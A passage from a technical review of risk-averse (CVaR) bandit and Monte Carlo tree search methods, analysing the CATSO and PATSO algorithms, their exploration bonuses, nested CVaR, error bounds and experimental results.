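The price learner's ability to sample several times per round doesn't carry over to bandits. It draws $n$ losses from one unchanged distribution, but its regret counts the round only once. In a bandit problem, each of those samples would be a round with its own loss, and the distributions could drift in between. If we count every sample and hold the drift budget fixed, the bound on average regret falls only like $N^{-1/9}$ for $N$ total samples, even at the best sampling rate for convex costs. Halving the bound therefore takes 512 times as many samples.

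Separate arms also give the learner no gradient to follow. When the decision is continuous, such as a price, and costs are convex, the learner can try small changes around the current price to find out which way the best price has moved. In a bandit, playing one arm gives no information about the others, so a restart has to include new pulls of every arm that could have become the best.

Zhang gives a version of this for rewards without noise. Let $V$ be the budget for changes in the means. The learner pulls each arm once and permanently drops any arm whose reward is more than $2V$ below the highest, since such an arm can never catch up. At the start of each later block, the learner pulls every remaining arm once, then plays the best one for the rest of the block. With five arms, a million rounds and $V = 0.1$, blocks of about 3,200 rounds keep regret below roughly 1,300.

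This filter is much weaker for CVaR with noisy rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tail share is 0.1, and the distributions can move by 0.1 in total, an arm's CVaR can move by 1, which is the full range. The learner can then never safely drop an arm.

When the choices are separate arms, a changing tail share is easier to handle than drifting rewards. If the learner has stored its past rewards, it can recompute every arm's CVaR at the new tail share without discarding any data. Suppose arm B in the crash example crashes in 5% of pulls. Its CVaR is 1.7 at a tail share of 0.5 and −3.5 at 0.1, while arm A's is always 1. A learner that becomes more cautious has been playing B, so it already has the data it needs to switch to A. Becoming less cautious is harder, because the learner has been avoiding B and may have too few pulls of it to tell that B is now the better arm.

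## When the learner's own search causes the drift

In Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures, the learner's own exploration changes the reward distributions, whereas in most of the problems so far they change regardless of what the learner does. In October 2026, Trinh and colleagues published CATSO and PATSO, two tree-search algorithms that maximise CVaR. In this section, outcomes are rewards and $\alpha$ is the tail share.

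### A bandit at every node

Tree search uses a simulator to plan a decision. The current state is the root of a tree, and every state the planner might reach from it is a node. In each simulation, the planner starts at the root and picks an action at every node until it reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet. It estimates that state's value by playing on with a simple fixed policy, then updates the nodes along its path. AlphaGo and its successors use versions of this method to play board games.

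Each node in the search tree is a bandit whose arms are the available actions, and the standard algorithm, UCT, applies UCB1 at every node. An action's reward includes everything the planner earns further down the tree, where it is still learning what to do. As *POLY-HOOT* (2020) explains, the rewards at a node drift because the policies below it keep changing.

In the crash example, suppose one action at the root ends the run with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a node with arms A and B, where B crashes in 10% of pulls. At a tail share of 0.1, the CVaRs of A and B are 1 and −10, so a planner that reaches this node should play A, and the node is worth 1. While the planner tries both arms equally often, the average CVaR of its choices is −4.5. This average rises to −0.1 when A gets 90% of the visits and to 0.89 when A gets 99%. The second action therefore looks much worse than stopping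 at first and better later, although neither A nor B has changed.

An arm in this kind of problem changes only when the planner plays it, so the planner can prevent an improvement by giving up on a branch before learning to play it well. In the earlier problems, an arm could improve while the planner was playing others, and the planner could miss the change.

### How CATSO and PATSO work

For each action at each node, the planner keeps a list of past results and the number of times each occurred. A simulation then works as follows:

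1. For each action at the current node, the planner draws random weights for the listed results, based on their counts, and computes the CVaR of the weighted list. This is the same Thompson sampling step as in M-CVTS.
2. It adds a bonus of $C\,t^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the node, $n$ is the number of visits to the action and $C$ is a constant. It takes the action with the largest total.
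3. The simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. If $s'$ is already in the tree, the planner repeats the first two steps there. Otherwise it estimates the value of $s'$ with the fixed policy.
4. On the way back to the root, the planner adds $r + \gamma \hat{V}(s')$ to the action's list. Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the current estimate of the next state's value, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.
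5. It sets the node's value to the average CVaR of its actions, weighted by visits:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{t}\, \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a .$$

After the last simulation, the planner recommends the root action with the highest estimated CVaR, without random weights or a bonus.

The two algorithms store results differently. CATSO rounds each result to the nearest value on a grid and starts with a count of one for every grid value. Trinh and colleagues bound the resulting error by a multiple of the grid spacing divided by $\alpha$. For a single action, this bound is looser than necessary, because rounding moves each result by at most half the spacing and therefore moves the CVaR by at most that much.

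PATSO stores the exact results in a list. To save memory, a capped version merges the two closest values into their weighted average when the list is full. Merging can only raise the CVaR, so it may make an action look slightly safer than it is. After a single visit, the list has one item, which receives all the weight in every draw, so early exploration depends entirely on the bonus.

### Why the bonus has to be larger

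The bonus in UCT is the UCB1 margin, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, which assumes independent rewards. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) pointed out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that rewards inside a tree aren't independent, so the original convergence proof for UCT was incomplete. They proved that a version of UCT with a larger, polynomial bonus converges, and Trinh and colleagues use the same bonus.

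Trinh and colleagues assume a much weaker limit on errors. After $n$ visits, the chance that an estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $c/(n\varepsilon^2)$, for some constant $c$. If $\varepsilon$ is the logarithmic bonus, this chance is at most $c/(2\ln t)$, which falls very slowly as $t$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is the polynomial bonus with $C = 1$, it is at most $c/\sqrt{t}$. The table compares the two bonuses for an action with 100 visits.

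| Visits to the node | Logarithmic bonus | Polynomial bonus | Limit on the chance of a larger error, logarithmic | Same limit, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 1.0 | c/18 | c/100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.61 | 10 | c/37 | c/10,000 |

With the logarithmic bonus, the index of the best action could therefore be too low in a few percent of rounds even after 100 million visits. The larger bonus makes such errors rare and grows quickly enough to bring the planner back to a branch that looked bad at first.

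The polynomial bonus requires more exploration. The planner keeps visiting a poor action until the bonus is smaller than the gap $\Delta$ to the best one, which takes about $C^2\sqrt{t}/\Delta^2$ visits. For a gap of 0.5 and $C = 1$, that is 400 of the first 10,000 visits, compared with 74 under the logarithmic bonus. Even if nothing drifts, the planner does not achieve the logarithmic regret that Thompson sampling achieves for fixed arms.

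In the worst case, the larger, polynomial bonus is still far too small. Coquelin and Munos (2014) proposed it in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, before Shah and colleagues analysed it, and showed how it can fail. In their example tree, the planner can stop or continue at each of $D$ steps. Stopping at once gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, and each further step lowers the reward for stopping by $1/D$. The planner receives 1 only if it continues to the end. The time to find this reward grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with $D$ under the logarithmic bonus, and is doubly exponential in $D$ under the polynomial bonus.

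Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and found a similar result for the bonus in AlphaGo, which is proportional to $\sqrt{t}/n$. At a depth of 25, a planner with the polynomial bonus needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations, whereas trying every path takes about 34 million. (Their final formula gives only 65,536 at this depth, but applying their inequality level by level confirms the larger figure.)

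### Nested CVaR

CATSO and PATSO estimate nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R + \gamma V(S')\big), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) .$$

Here $R$ is the random reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $S'$ is the random next state. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and works up to the root. This suits tree search because each node needs only one value from each node below it.

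*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example of how nested CVaR differs from applying CVaR once to the final outcome. A gamble pays 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the player chooses between a certain 0 and a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At a tail share of 0.1, a plan to take the lottery has a CVaR of 0.7 over the whole gamble, compared with 0 for a plan to take the certain 0. But if the player reaches the second choice and applies the same measure there, the lottery has a CVaR of −2, so the player abandons the plan. Nested CVaR evaluates the second choice first, so a player who uses it plans to take the certain 0 from the start and keeps to that plan.

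The drawback is that nested CVaR compounds caution at each step. With a tail share of 0.1, it treats a bad outcome that follows three successive 10% chances as certain, although the probability is 0.1%. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the planner accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

### An error bound for drift that dies out

Trinh and colleagues state that after $N$ simulations, the expected error of the root's estimated value is at most $C'/\sqrt{N}$ for some constant $C'$. This rate follows from the bonus, which leads the search to visit poor actions on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ times, so their share of the weighted average is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

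The bound requires the drift to die out, with each action's estimated CVaR settling at a limit. Trinh and colleagues derive this convergence from the tree's structure. At the bottom, the fixed policy produces results from an unchanging distribution. Once the values at one level settle, the distributions at the level above settle too, and so on up to the root.

Because the drift fades, the planner doesn't have to forget old results. If the error of a node's value after $k$ visits is at most $b/\sqrt{k}$, the average error of the first $n$ results is at most $2b/\sqrt{n}$, only twice the bound on the latest result's error. But old results distort CVaR more than they distort the mean. In the crash example, suppose the first 50 results stored for the second root action are −4.5 and all later ones are 1. The mean reaches 0.45 after 500 visits, but the CVaR at a tail share of 0.1 takes 5,000 visits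 to do so, because the early results all fall in the tail.

The proof has a gap where drift matters most. Its bounds on visits to poor actions come from lemmas that assume each action's results have a fixed distribution, but the main theorem applies them to actions whose distributions drift. Shah and colleagues proved such a bound for drifting actions, but only for mean rewards and simulators without random transitions. Their error bounds weaken at each level up the tree, so the bounds at the bottom must be extremely strong.

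The constant $C'$ can also be enormous. The argument for the 25-step tree applies to PATSO with $C = 1$ and no discounting, because no result from the long branch can exceed the best reward found there. The root's estimate therefore stays at least 0.04 too low for $10^{100}$ simulations, so $C'$ is at least $4 \times 10^{48}$ for this tree.

Trinh and colleagues bound a quantity they call simple regret, which they define as the true value of the root minus its estimate. The term usually means the loss from taking the recommended action. A planner could have a small error by their definition and still recommend a poor action, or the reverse.

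### Change from outside

A real environment can keep changing for as long as the planner operates in it, but the assumption behind CATSO and PATSO explicitly excludes persistent drift. The planner handles such drift poorly because it never discards old data. The polynomial bonus still provides plenty of exploration, as the share of visits to a poor action falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, comparable to the share of forced exploration in M-UCB.

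Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 for the first million visits to the node and 1 after that. With $C = 1$, the planner has about 4,000 zeros from the second arm when the change happens, and it still tries that arm about once every 500 visits. But at a tail share of 0.1, those zeros fill the whole tail until the arm has 40,000 results. At the planner's rate of exploration, that takes until about the 100-millionth visit.

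*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) presents a tree search for environments whose changes aren't caused by the learner. The planner has an accurate model of the present but not of how the environment will change. It assumes a limit on how fast rewards and transitions can change, and plans for the worst change within that limit. For example, if average rewards can move by up to 0.01 per step, a reward ten steps ahead may be up to 0.1 lower than it is now. The drift can continue indefinitely, but a planner that looks further ahead has to allow for more of it.

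*Act as You Learn* (2024) adapts this approach to Monte Carlo tree search. Both papers call their methods risk-averse, but the risk they address is how the environment might change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner maximises the expected reward under the worst change, so it doesn't protect against bad luck in a known environment.

### The planning experiments

Trinh and colleagues tested their algorithms in five simulated environments with 50 random seeds each. The planners ran 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, and the recommended policy was then run 200 times as a test. The study compared the algorithms with UCT and two variants, MaxUCT and PowerUCT, which all maximise the mean and gave similar results. The table shows the CVaR of the total reward and the average number of catastrophes, such as falling off a cliff or going bankrupt, in these 200 test runs.

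| Environment (tail share) | CVaR: UCT | CATSO | PATSO | Catastrophes: UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure (0.25) | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous vehicle (0.05) | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky shortcut (0.05) | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game (0.25) | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze (0.25) | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

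CATSO and PATSO do much better than UCT in three environments. In the treasure problem, the safe option gives 2, while the risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. Both algorithms avoid every loss but give up the risky option's average reward of 194. The paper describes the mean-reward planners as competitive on expected return, but its full results table doesn't include that measure.

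In the vehicle problem, CATSO's CVaR is only 0.3 better than UCT's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it has slightly more catastrophes. Trinh and colleagues describe highway costs as usually low, with rare extremes. But by their figures, a highway step costs 10 in 40% of cases and 4.8 on average, so it is a poor choice even for a planner that maximises the mean reward. The trade-off between mean and risk is between streets, which cost 3.4 on average but up to 5, and lanes, which always cost 4. Seven steps on streets have a CVaR of about −31.1 and seven on lanes have −28, close to the results for UCT and PATSO.

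CATSO's starting counts may be part of the problem. CATSO used 101 grid values here, each with a starting count of one. If the grid runs from −40 to 0 and 1,000 simulations all return −28, the starting counts lower the estimated CVaR from −28 to about −31.

In the betting game, CATSO has far fewer bankruptcies than UCT, while PATSO's CVaR is only slightly better than UCT's. Neither CATSO nor PATSO finds the safest policy, never betting, which has a CVaR of 0. The reported CVaRs seem to cover a smaller share of the worst runs than the 0.25 listed. UCT went bankrupt in only about 21 of 200 runs, yet its CVaR equals what appears to be a total loss. That fits the worst 5% of runs much better than the worst quarter.

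The vehicle and betting problems are also where CATSO and PATSO differ most. In both, the algorithm with the smaller value error had the worse CVaR in the test runs. In the vehicle problem, CATSO's error was 1.4 and PATSO's was 5.1, but PATSO chose the safer route. The error bound is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm makes safer decisions. The test runs also apply CVaR once to the total reward, whereas the planners optimise nested CVaR.

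The theory doesn't cover the exact versions in these tests. CATSO expanded its grid during the search, and PATSO merged results to save memory. Trinh and colleagues also tuned $C$, the grid size and the tail share for their own algorithms in each environment, although the tail share is part of the objective.

Because all the comparison methods maximise the mean, the experiments mainly show that a planner makes safer choices when it optimises for safety. They don't include a CVaR planner with a logarithmic bonus, which would have tested whether the polynomial bonus helps. They also omit other risk-aware tree searches, such as the one in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025), which maximises the average reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. It increases the penalty on risky actions whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit.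 In the treasure problem, such a planner could still pursue the 500 if its limit allowed a loss of 10.
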